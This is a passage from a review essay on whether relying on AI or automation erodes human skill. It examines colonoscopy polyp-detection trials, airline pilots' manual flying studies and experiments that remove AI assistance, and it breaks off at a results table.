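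Most of the inexperienced group's rise in detection rate, from 31.9% before the AI to 36.3% after its removal, probably came from a change in which doctors did the colonoscopies rather than from lasting learning. The three of the seven endoscopists with the lowest initial detection rates did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, which helped raise the group average. If each endoscopist had done the same share of the group's colonoscopies as in the first phase, the group's rate after removal would have been 30.1%, slightly below where it began.

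The inexperienced endoscopists also saw different patients in the last phase than in the first. The median age rose from 56 to 61, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 25.8% to 15.1%. Endoscopists find polyps more often in older patients and less often in patients with that disease. Based on the trial's estimates of how age, sex and the reason for the colonoscopy affect detection, this shift would have raised the detection rate from 31.9% to roughly 37% with no change in skill. The odds ratio of 1.03 adjusts for differences between endoscopists but not for these differences between patients.

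The two explanations may overlap, since the doctors who did little in the last phase could be the ones who had seen most of the patients with bowel disease. To the extent that the explanations are separate, there was some decline that the ratio of 1.03 does not reflect. The trial is therefore weak evidence about this group, although Pedersen and colleagues argue that their results count against skill erosion "at least for nonexperienced endoscopists".

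Because the phases came in a fixed order, gains from experience could also have canceled a loss from AI. Inexperienced endoscopists did their last-phase colonoscopies an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and they may still have been improving. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge this time effect, and cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, which would mean less improvement to offset a loss. Their own analysis found no significant effect of time, but time and phase advanced together, so the data can hardly separate them. A comparison group of endoscopists at the same clinics who never received the AI would have shown how much detection changes over those months without it.

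The experienced group gives a cleaner comparison. Its patients had the same median age before and after the AI, and the reasons for their colonoscopies shifted only slightly, in ways that roughly cancel out. Detection rates still ranged from 11.6% to 37.3% across its six doctors in the first phase. Three of them found polyps less often after the AI than before it, and the other three found them more often. Each doctor did only 50 to 300 colonoscopies per phase, so chance could have produced each of these changes.

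The experienced endoscopists might have lost nothing for a simpler reason. They found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some endoscopists disliked the system's sound signal, and suggest that experienced doctors may be averse to a tool meant to improve their performance. In Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), *When AI Meets Expertise*, most late-career endoscopists among 13 Canadians interviewed about CADe had stopped using it because they found its alerts distracting and rarely useful. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how common either habit is. If the same pattern holds in Norway, the trial has the least unaided data on the doctors most likely to depend on the AI.

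### Three years with AI in half the rooms

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a single Japanese hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which left 4,712 patients, half in each group. They classed endoscopists as high detectors if their ADR before the AI was at least 25%, and as low detectors otherwise.

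The matching accounted for age, sex, the reason for the colonoscopy and how well the bowel had been cleaned, according to a conference abstract on the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025). With AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 40.5% of patients, compared with 32.4% without it. That gap doesn't show whether unaided skill had changed, so the researchers used cumulative sum charts to track only the colonoscopies done without AI over time.

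A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score of a clinician's results and shows when they drift towards a good or a bad standard. The person drawing the chart first chooses two rates. Suppose that an ADR of 30% is acceptable and one of 20% is not. The chance of finding nothing is then 0.70 at the acceptable rate and 0.80 at the unacceptable one. Two logarithms turn these into a weight:

P = ln(0.80 / 0.70) = 0.134

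Q = ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.405

s = Q / (P + Q) = 0.75

Each colonoscopy without an adenoma adds 1 − s, or 0.25, to the score, and each one with an adenoma subtracts s, or 0.75. Over 100 colonoscopies, the score would fall by about 5 for an endoscopist with an ADR of 30%, rise by about 5 for one with an ADR of 20%, and stay level for one with an ADR of 25%. The chart has two horizontal lines, which are about 4 above and 4 below zero for a 10% risk of error in each direction. A score that drops below the lower line is evidence of acceptable performance, and a score that climbs above the upper line is evidence of unacceptable performance. A score between the lines is inconclusive.

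The high detectors' scores in Japan dropped below the acceptable line, which the researchers interpret as faster learning. The low detectors' scores stayed between the lines. Both reports conclude that unaided detection did not decline.

The method can miss a decline in an endoscopist's skill because it compares them with a fixed standard, not with their own past performance. On this chart, an endoscopist with an ADR of 40% lowers the score by 15 points per 100 colonoscopies. If AI cut that ADR to 34%, the score would fall by 9 points per 100 instead. The line would slope down less steeply but stay in the acceptable region, even though the endoscopist's ADR had dropped by six percentage points, as much as the Polish average.

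The charts also covered few procedures per person. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of endoscopists at 53, so they did an average of about 44 of the analysed unaided colonoscopies each over three years. In the example above, an endoscopist with an acceptable ADR would need 60 or more, on average, to cross the line. Misawa and colleagues tested the scores in blocks of 50, and the average endoscopist did not complete one block. The charts can therefore show something about groups of endoscopists but little about individuals, and a group's line can move because different members are doing the work, as the Norwegian figures show. The method also depends on sample size, because a score needs enough cases to move away from zero, although *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the editorial that accompanied the study, calls it independent of sample size.

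### How three years of learning could hide a loss

Endoscopists who stay at one hospital for three years may improve for reasons unrelated to AI, such as practice, feedback or better equipment. Suppose a group's ADR would have risen from 30% to 36% in that time without AI, but using AI reduced that gain by four points, leaving their unaided ADR at 32%. Researchers would see a two-point improvement and report no deskilling. That would be true of the measured rate, even though the doctors' unaided ADR would be four points lower than if they had not used AI.

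Detecting that loss would require a comparison with endoscopists who learned over the same years without AI. The Japanese study included patients examined without AI, but its charts were meant to show how AI affected the same doctors' standard colonoscopies. These patients therefore don't provide a comparison with doctors who had never used AI. Pedersen and colleagues raise this objection to both the Japanese study and their own.

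The two groups of patients may also have differed in ways that the matching did not capture. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, points out that endoscopists working without AI found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and larger, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI distracts endoscopists from serious lesions by drawing attention to trivial ones. But cancers are usually easy to see, so distraction seems unlikely to make endoscopists miss half of them. It is at least as likely that sicker patients went to the rooms without AI, since the hospital did not assign rooms at random. If so, unaided detection looked better than it would have with comparable patients. However, Misawa and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of patients with an advanced adenoma (4.7% without AI,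 4.1% with it), so the difference between the groups may depend on how one counts the lesions.

The editorial calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term CADe use does not deskill endoscopists. It also notes that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system on its research team. Given these limits and the charts, the editorial's claim is too strong. The study does make it unlikely that unaided detection collapses when endoscopists work with AI for years.

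### Why the three studies may differ

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, describes the research on deskilling as inconsistent. Yuichi Mori, of the University of Oslo, is an author of the Norwegian trial, the Japanese abstract and the Polish study, so rivalry between research groups doesn't explain the disagreement. The studies themselves differ in several ways.

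| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How endoscopists used AI | On some days and not others | Throughout one phase, then not at all | In some rooms and not others |
| When they worked unaided | During the first months of AI use | After the AI was gone | Alongside AI use, for three years |
| Measure | ADR | Share with a polyp of 5 mm or more | ADR |
| Patients | Diagnostic and follow-up, without inflammatory bowel disease | Mostly with symptoms, 13% with inflammatory bowel disease | About two-thirds for screening or after a stool test |
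| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline |

The choice of measure could explain much of the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results. In Poland, the overall ADR fell while the rate of advanced adenomas, which are mostly larger, hardly changed. If the endoscopists there had mainly stopped noticing adenomas smaller than 5 mm, the loss would not have shown up at all in the Norwegian measure.

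A loss of skill is harder to detect when a study includes patients who rarely have anything to find. In the Norwegian trial, experienced endoscopists found a polyp of 5 mm or more in fewer than one in ten patients with inflammatory bowel disease, compared with about half of those returning for a check after earlier polyps or cancer. But patients with inflammatory bowel disease were only about 8% of the experienced group's patients, so they can't explain much of that group's result.

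Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect fades once AI use stops, which fits the Norwegian result but not the Japanese one. Like the Polish endoscopists, those in Japan worked both with and without AI over the same period, which in Japan lasted three years.

The Japanese result is consistent with a temporary drop that fades as endoscopists get used to the AI. If unaided ADR fell by six points for the first three months and then recovered, the average loss over 36 months would be half a point, too small to detect in 2,356 colonoscopies. The Polish data end after those first months, so they cannot show whether a recovery followed. The Polish drop may also have had little to do with AI, since the centres' patients and workload changed in the same winter.

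### Could a habit of looking explain it?

The most developed explanation for a temporary loss is a temporary change in how endoscopists look at the screen. To explain the Polish fall, AI must change where or how they look, and the change must persist when the AI is off and be large enough to lower detection. To fit the Norwegian result, the change must also disappear soon after the AI is withdrawn.

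There is good evidence that AI changes where people look while it is on. In the eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, viewers' eyes travelled less far when CADe was marking polyps. The median distance fell by about 8% among experienced staff and 3% among novices. Only 17 people had usable eye-tracking data, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that experience protects people from the effect. In a study of 12 radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women, described in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, the radiologists spent more time on regions with real lesions when they had AI support, and detected cancer more accurately.

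A shorter eye path does not necessarily mean a worse search. Troya's viewers watched the same clips both times, so a shorter path also means a slower gaze. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, an analysis of data from a randomised trial, links slow eye movement to finding more adenomas, including advanced ones, because a lesion may go unrecognised if the gaze rests on it for less than about a tenth of a second. Looking at less of the bowel wall would be harmful, but Troya and colleagues measured how far the eyes travelled, and their heatmaps of the area covered show only two viewers.

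*Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) did measure coverage. In this mammography experiment, 52 people with no medical expertise searched synthetic images resembling breast tissue for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer. In one condition, participants searched alone. In the other, they searched alone first and then saw the computer's marks. They covered significantly less of the image during that first search than in the condition without marks, which the researchers call a safety-net effect.

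This result is closer to the Polish situation than Troya's is, because participants changed how they searched while the machine was giving no help. But they knew help was coming, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit lasts once people stop expecting help.

Although their search was narrower, the participants did not find measurably fewer of the targets that the computer failed to mark than when searching alone (p = 0.38). The test may have been too small to detect a difference. *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) reused the images and set-up of an earlier experiment and left only four of the 40 targets in each image set unmarked. If the 2019 experiment also left so few unmarked, it could have detected only a very large drop in performance.

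The 2020 experiments also suggest that the effect depends on how the computer offers help. The computer showed a mark only when a participant clicked on a suspicious spot, so people had to search before they could get help. Their coverage of the image did not drop, at 66.0% with the aid and 65.1% without it. CADe systems in colonoscopy draw boxes unprompted, so the 2019 set-up is the closer comparison, although colonoscopy boxes appear during the search, not after it.

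A trial that steered endoscopists' gaze suggests that such a change in gaze could lower detection by six points. In the EYE-SIGHT trial, described in the American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, researchers randomly assigned 400 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the endoscopist received feedback from eye tracking. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with the feedback and 39.2% without it. That 14-point gain makes a six-point loss from poorer gaze plausible, but the comparison is loose, because the feedback directed the endoscopists' attention while they worked, and AI might alter their gaze much less.

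No experiment has shown a carry-over from AI days to AI-off days. Troya and colleagues came closest to testing for one. They compared reaction times in the first and second sessions and concluded that a three-week break had removed any effect of the first. That fits a habit that fades quickly, but the test followed only one session with 29 short videos and measured reaction times, which CADe had not changed.

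The Norwegian trial's published averages can't fill this gap. Its experienced endoscopists each did about 174 colonoscopies after the AI was removed. Suppose a habit lowered their detection rate by six points at first, and the loss faded exponentially, with about 63% of it gone after ten colonoscopies. The average loss over the whole phase would be about 0.3 points, so a single rate for the phase could not distinguish a week-long habit from no habit.

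The registry records the order of the procedures, so researchers could compare each endoscopist's first 20 colonoscopies after AI was removed with the first phase. The 13 endoscopists would together provide about 260 colonoscopies, enough to reliably detect a drop of eight or nine points but not one of six. The Polish schedule allows a similar check, because if a habit carries over, detection on days without AI should be lowest right after a run of AI days and higher after several days without it.

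One Norwegian result suggests that endoscopists did not search less carefully with AI. Both groups took longer over the inspection while the AI was on, at least among patients from whom the endoscopist removed nothing, the only ones with usable times. The extra time could reflect more careful looking or time spent dismissing false alarms.

### Few results from other fields

Most recent studies of AI in colonoscopy measure assisted performance, including the large study of US veterans' clinics that Calafiore (2026) describes in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. Outside colonoscopy, evidence on unaided work after routine AI use is even scarcer. Sánchez searched the literature on AI and clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of changed skill in only one study, the Polish one. Even with the Norwegian and Japanese studies, which Sánchez did not count, all the direct evidence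 comes from colonoscopy.

Many experiments in radiology and pathology compare readers with and without AI on the same cases. They can reveal automation bias, but a reader's unaided score measures deskilling only if it can be compared with a score from before the reader began using AI at work. In ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, and that the concern is based on studies of other kinds of imaging and on theories of how people work with machines.

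## Airline pilots and manual flying

Airline pilots have worked with advanced automation since the late 1970s. It raises the same question about unaided skill as AI does, though it is not AI in today's sense. Researchers have studied this question by testing pilots in simulators with the automation switched off. Most results suggest that some skills weaken when pilots seldom use them. But the researchers nearly always tested each pilot only once, so they had to infer a decline by comparing pilots with each other or with the standard that pilots must once have met.

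### What the automation took over

An autopilot steers the aircraft and an autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight director works out which control movements will keep the aircraft on its path and shows them on the main display, so a pilot flying by hand only has to follow its cues. Pilots enter the route into the flight management system before departure, and the system then tracks the aircraft's position, calculates its path and directs the autopilot from one point to the next. Other systems monitor the instruments and warn the crew when one fails.

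A pilot without this help needs three kinds of skill. The first is controlling the aircraft by hand. The second is scanning, which means reading several instruments in turn and combining the readings into a picture of what the aircraft is doing. The third is the mental work of knowing where the aircraft is, remembering what to do next and noticing when an instrument is wrong.

Pilots can switch off the autopilot, flight director and flight management system separately, so they can lose practice in one skill and not in others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots about their habits. Eleven at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, which gives practice in controlling the aircraft by hand but not in scanning the instruments. Two at least sometimes flew with both off,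 which pilots call flying on raw data. None practised navigating without the flight management system.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner and colleagues then tested the same 16 pilots, who all flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines and averaged 17,844 flying hours. In a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, climbing away instead of landing. The researchers varied the automation and counted errors large enough to matter in operation: more than 10 knots off the assigned speed, more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude, or so far off course that the course needle reached the end of its scale.

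| Error | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, off course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Arrival, speed | 4 of 48 (8%) | 11 of 48 (23%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Arrival, altitude | 1 of 48 (2%) | 5 of 48 (10%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Approach, too high or too low | Not tested | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Approach, speed | Not tested | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 (6%) |
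| Missed approach, speed | Not tested | 2 of 32 (6%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |

Only the difference in speed errors during the missed approach was statistically significant. In one sentence, Casner and colleagues describe the flight-director condition as the worse one, which contradicts their table. They conclude that control and scanning were mostly intact but somewhat rusty. The speed errors on arrival may not reflect lost flying skill, since the researchers suspect that some pilots misunderstood how the autothrottle behaves when the autopilot is off.

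The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight management system. They could still work the old equipment, and 15 of 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, but only one completed the exercise without an error in following the procedure. Four did not start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, four failed to set the final course to the runway, and seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach. Three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away.

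The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not handle it well. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of 16 strayed from their altitude, including all five who never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the other half set it off between four and 13 times.

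### How much of this is decline

Casner and colleagues measured these pilots' unaided performance but had no baseline, so they inferred a decline from the pilots' histories. All 16 said they had received considerable training in raw-data flying and beacon navigation early in their careers, and 13 said the same about puzzling instrument readings. Professional pilots could presumably once do these things, but nobody knows how many errors these 16 would have made in the same simulator twenty years earlier.

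The lack of a baseline matters most for the experiment's best-known conclusion, that thinking skills fade more than control skills. The pilots made more errors on the thinking tasks. But if 7 of 16 pilots misjudge a missed approach point and 1 of 48 arrival legs goes off course, the first task may always have been harder. To show that one skill had declined more than the other, the researchers would have needed a baseline for each.

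The conditions were also harsher than on a real flight. Most of the pilots did not know the airport, and a second pilot, who worked for the researchers, carried out instructions but did not point out mistakes. A normal crew would probably have caught some of these errors. The sample was small, so the 44% figure (seven of 16 pilots) has a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 67%.

Casner and colleagues had predicted the pattern, which makes it more credible than their experiment alone would. They drew on a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying and tested them again four months later. Hand-eye skills had largely survived, while memory for procedures and awareness of position had deteriorated significantly. That study measured the same pilots before and after the break, but they had not flown at all in between, whereas the 747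 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year.

Casner and colleagues also tried to find out why some pilots did worse than others. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the flight management system was navigating and 5% when it was not. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the automation ran it. If so, the problem is more a changed habit than a lack of practice, and getting pilots to follow along more actively might help. But easily distracted pilots might make more errors with or without years of automation. The study had 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1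 to 0.8.

### Recent practice in 66 Boeing 737 pilots

If lack of practice erodes flying skill, pilots who often fly by hand should do it better than those who seldom do. Ebbatson tested this on 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-cost airline in a 2009 doctoral thesis at Cranfield University, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*.

The pilots flew a simulated approach with one engine shut down and without autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They had to follow the instrument landing system (ILS), whose radio beams guide an aircraft to the runway. The localiser beam shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the centreline, and the glide slope beam shows whether it is too high or too low. There was a crosswind, and low cloud hid the runway throughout, so every pilot also had to fly a missed approach. An examiner rated each pilot, and the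 simulator recorded the flight path and the pilot's control movements.

The examiners rated 78% of the pilots as flying to a desirable standard and the other 22% as tolerable. Total flying hours had no significant relationship with any measure of performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily on the ILS. After allowing for total hours, the correlation between recent hand-flown approaches and airspeed deviation was −0.436, so recent practice accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation between pilots in airspeed control. With 46 pilots, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.65 to −0.16.

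The evidence for Ebbatson's conclusion that recent practice matters more than hand-flying experience over a whole career is weaker than it looks. He compared each kind of experience with 74 measures of performance and found 12 significant correlations for recent practice and six for career experience, measured as hours on less automated aircraft. The published p-values imply that he used a two-sided test for career experience but a one-sided test for recent practice, which counts an effect only in the expected direction and so accepts weaker correlations as significant. With a two-sided test for both, recent practice has five significant correlations and career experience still has six, while chance alone would produce about four among 74 measures.

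The airspeed result holds up under either test and has the clearest practical meaning, because many handling accidents involve poor speed control. Career experience was related to how pilots moved the controls but not to how accurately they flew.

The correlation does not establish that practice made the pilots fly better. They reported between none and ten manual approaches in the month, and Ebbatson notes that the number depends partly on their routes and the weather, and partly on their attitude to risk. A pilot who flies well by hand may choose to do it more often. The timing of the test, on the other hand, probably hid some of the differences between pilots, because they had all just passed their annual licence check in the simulator and so had recently practised flying by hand.

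### Long-haul and short-haul crews

Comparing pilots whose schedules determine how often they land largely avoids the problem of self-selection. Long-haul pilots fly as many hours as short-haul pilots but land far less often. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) used this difference to study 126 randomly selected pilots at a European airline. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later paper on the same pilots, reports the make-up of the four groups.

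| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flying hours | Landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers (Airbus A320) | 39 | 30.1 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers (Airbus A340) | 28 | 36.4 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains (Airbus A320) | 30 | 43.0 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains (Airbus A340) | 29 | 49.8 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

All the pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study flew a ten-minute approach to Munich on raw data, in gusty wind and low cloud, after the autopilot and flight director failed. The strongest predictor of deviation from the ILS path was a pilot's fleet, with long-haul pilots flying less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

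An earlier paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared the two most different groups, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. It probably includes some of the same pilots, so it is not independent confirmation. The captains' typical deviation was more than twice that of the first officers, both from the localiser (0.025 against 0.010 dots, the unit marked on the cockpit display) and from the glide slope (0.035 against 0.015). Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) exceeded the one-dot limit used in licence tests. The difference in average accuracy is far too large to be chance, but with so few pilots the difference in how many exceeded the limit is not statistically significant (p of about 0.07).

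The researchers compared short-haul pilots, who land 16 times a month, with long-haul pilots, who land three times a month, and inferred how a pilot's flying would change after moving from one schedule to the other. They did not follow any pilots through such a move, so the inference holds only if the two groups would have flown equally well on the same schedule.

Differences in manual flying skill could reflect age rather than lack of practice. The long-haul captains in the 57-pilot comparison were on average 20 years older than the first officers, so that comparison can't separate the two explanations. The four groups in the larger sample partly separate them. Long-haul first officers were about seven years younger than short-haul captains but had made far fewer landings, so they should have flown better if age were the main cause and worse if lack of practice were. Fleet (long-haul or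 short-haul) was the strongest predictor of performance, which points to practice, and the researchers found only minor effects of rank and age.

The design has no such safeguard against differences between the aircraft. Every long-haul pilot flew an A340 simulator and every short-haul pilot an A320 simulator, and the A340 is more than four times as heavy. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that Airbus designed the two to handle alike and that the A340 may even be steadier in gusts. Their argument is plausible, but we can't test it with these data.

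The pilots' recent training also differed. In their last two simulator sessions, the long-haul captains in the smaller comparison had mostly practised making command decisions, while the first officers had practised flying by hand. Some of the gap might therefore close after a session or two of hand-flying practice.

Part of the gap may also reflect how pilots choose to fly. The 2018 analysis distinguishes pilots who keep correcting small errors from those who hold a smooth path slightly to one side of the ideal one. On the glide slope, short-haul pilots kept correcting in 78% of cases and long-haul pilots in 57%. The researchers had told all the pilots to fly as accurately as possible, so tolerating small errors went against the instructions, but it is a different problem from being unable to correct them.

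Long-haul pilots also land less often mainly because their flights are long, not because they rely more on automation. The comparison is good evidence that pilots fly less precisely when they have few chances to practise, but it doesn't show whether automation has the same effect. A 1995 study by Veillette addresses that question more directly. According to Ebbatson, it compared pilots of two versions of the same airliner, one with traditional instruments and little automation and the other highly automated, and found that pilots of the automated version strayed further from their intended path. The study avoids the difference between aircraft that complicates the Airbus results, but Veillette did not record how much each pilot had recently flown by hand.

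In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) found that 12 pilots of large airliners did about as well on raw-data manoeuvres as 18 pilots of smaller ones. The 30 US airline pilots flew five manoeuvres without a briefing, and a check pilot graded each from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline pilot's licence. The average grades ranged from below 2.4 for holding, which pilots almost never fly on raw data, to 3.2 for take-off. With groups that small, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or larger, and a five-point grade is a much coarser measure than a recording of the flight path. The pilots of large aircraft had also spent more time on older, less automated types, which may have made up for their lack of landings.

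The licence standard Gillen used is closer to a baseline than anything in the comparisons between fleets, because every airline captain must have met it at some point. It is imperfect because candidates prepare for a licence test, while these pilots had no warning of what they would fly. The pilots' own views would not have revealed the problem, since all 30 agreed at least somewhat that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an ILS approach and a missed approach on raw data.

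The long-haul pilots' loss of precision is consistent with Casner's finding that control was mostly intact. Casner and colleagues counted an approach error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas the Airbus researchers measured deviations in fractions of a dot. Pilots could therefore become noticeably less precise and still make few errors by Casner's measure.

### What accidents can and cannot show

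Two accidents often come up in this debate. In 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, stalled and fell into the Atlantic after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. In 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, flew too slowly on its approach to San Francisco and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Haslbeck and colleagues cite both as signs of poor manual flying skill.

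Accident investigators can establish what a crew did and often what they had trained for, but they can't compare the crew with their own earlier performance. In the Air France case, the French investigators pointed out that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. If they never learnt those skills, they needed initial training rather than a refresher. In the Asiana case, the pilot at the controls was still training on the Boeing 777 and expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed. This was partly a misunderstanding of the automation, which a pilot with excellent manual skills could also have.

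In Casner's simulator test, 15 of 16 working pilots slowed to the point of a stall warning when they lost reliable airspeed readings, as the Air France crew did, although all but one of the 16 worked out what was wrong. Because trouble with this failure is common among professionals, it can't show that a particular crew had lost their skill.

Accident statistics have a similar weakness. A review by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which Ebbatson discusses, listed flight handling as a causal factor in 29% of fatal accidents to large public transport aircraft from 1997 to 2006. The review did not make clear whether flight handling included errors made through the autopilot. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, counted 73 cases of loss of control in flight between 2010 and 2024. In 41 of them, investigators cited poor manual flying, late recognition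 of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs, but late recognition may have nothing to do with manual skill.

The share of accidents that involve poor handling can rise even if pilots fly as well as before. If 30 of every 100 accidents involve poor handling and automation then prevents half of the other 70, the share rises from 30% to 46% (30 of 65). Accident records also leave out most cases in which a crew took over and coped. Ebbatson describes one from 2008, when a fault in a flight control computer pushed an Airbus A330's nose down in cruise. The crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and investigators praised their flying.

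### Measuring the same pilots twice

Evidence from aviation suggests that pilots lose some skills more than others. Pilots with little recent practice fly less precisely by hand, and there are signs that they have even more trouble with navigation and diagnosing faults. Researchers have rarely confirmed either finding by testing the same pilots before and after a period of relying on automation.

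In a master's thesis at Iowa State University, *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) identified the mental skills that flight planning requires, then randomly assigned people to do planning calculations by hand, with an automated aid, or alternating between the two. A journal article on the research, *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, describes its aim as finding out whether some of these skills degrade over time when people use automation. Random assignment removes the differences in age, rank and career that complicate comparisons between airline crews. The alternating group is useful because it resembles the Polish endoscopists' mixture of days with and without AI. But an experiment on flight-planning calculations can't show how quickly an airline captain loses skills built up over decades.

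Estimates of how fast working pilots lose skill can rest on very little evidence when the same pilots haven't been measured repeatedly. Leonidov models the loss with an exponential curve, R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt), where R is skill, t is time without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. He bases the rate for thinking skills on a decline of about 30% over four months, which he attributes to Casner and colleagues. Their paper contains no such figure, and they did not measure any pilot twice. A 30% loss in four months gives λ = 0.089 per month, and skill would then fall below Leonidov's minimum of 80% after two and a half months. If the true loss were 10% in four months, that would take about eight and a half months, so an airline that used this curve to schedule training could get the interval wrong by a factor of three.

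Ebbatson acknowledged in 2009 that his study measured pilots at only one point in time, and proposed testing the same pilots periodically as they moved from less automated to highly automated aircraft. He also suggested looking for declining skill in the flight data that airlines already record for safety monitoring. Those records would cover thousands of ordinary flights, but the usual alerts register only when an aircraft goes outside set limits, so they are too coarse to detect a gradual loss of precision. Finer measures of how pilots move the controls might detect it.

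Flight records have a case-mix problem too. Pilots choose when to fly by hand, and a pilot who has lost confidence may do it only in calm, clear weather, so the recorded flying would look better as the skill declined. Monitoring can also discourage practice. Ebbatson warns that pilots may leave the autopilot on if they expect questions about a poorly flown approach.

An airline could also test pilots who transfer between fleets. They would fly on raw data in the same simulator just before leaving short-haul flying and again a year later, when they are landing two or three times a month instead of 16. Giving the same two tests to colleagues who stayed on short-haul routes would show how much scores change without the transfer. The transferred pilots would not have flown the short-haul aircraft for a year, so a lower score could partly reflect unfamiliarity with it. A third test after a few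 practice sessions would help show how much of the loss was temporary.

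## Experiments that give people AI and then take it away

Studies of endoscopists and pilots mostly compare people whose use of AI or automation depended on the date, their schedule or their own choices, so other differences between them could affect the results. To avoid much of this problem, researchers usually assign people at random to practise with or without AI for a while, then test everyone without it.

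These experiments assign the AI at random, so the groups should start out alike in ability and motivation. If their test scores then differ by more than chance would explain, having the AI or losing it caused the difference. But most last about an hour or less, so they provide little evidence of how much skill professionals lose over months of real work.

### What a lower score can mean

People who practise without AI usually improve during the experiment. If the AI group then scores lower on the test, its members may have become worse, or they may only have missed the improvement. Trattner addresses this in a proposed protocol for testing AI fact-checking tools. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, recommends adding a group that spends the practice period on an unrelated activity. Let A be the test score of people who practised with AI, P the score of people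 who practised alone and N the score of people who did not practise. Then:

A − P = (A − N) + (N − P)

The left side is the gap that most experiments report. A − N is the effect of using the AI compared with not practising, and N − P is the benefit of practice that the AI users missed. Suppose P is 77% and A is 71%. If N is also 71%, the AI users lost nothing they had before. If N is 77%, practice had no benefit and using the AI lowered scores by six points. Experiments that measure only A and P, including the best-known ones, cannot distinguish these cases.

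### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked on 12 increasingly hard fraction problems, from single sums such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step problems. One group had a chatbot that already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot, and both groups worked on the same three problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants used the AI for only 10 to 15 minutes. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

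The table gives results for the three final problems. The effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores), so 0.5 means the groups differ by half a standard deviation.

| Experiment | Measure | Had used AI | Never had AI | Effect size |
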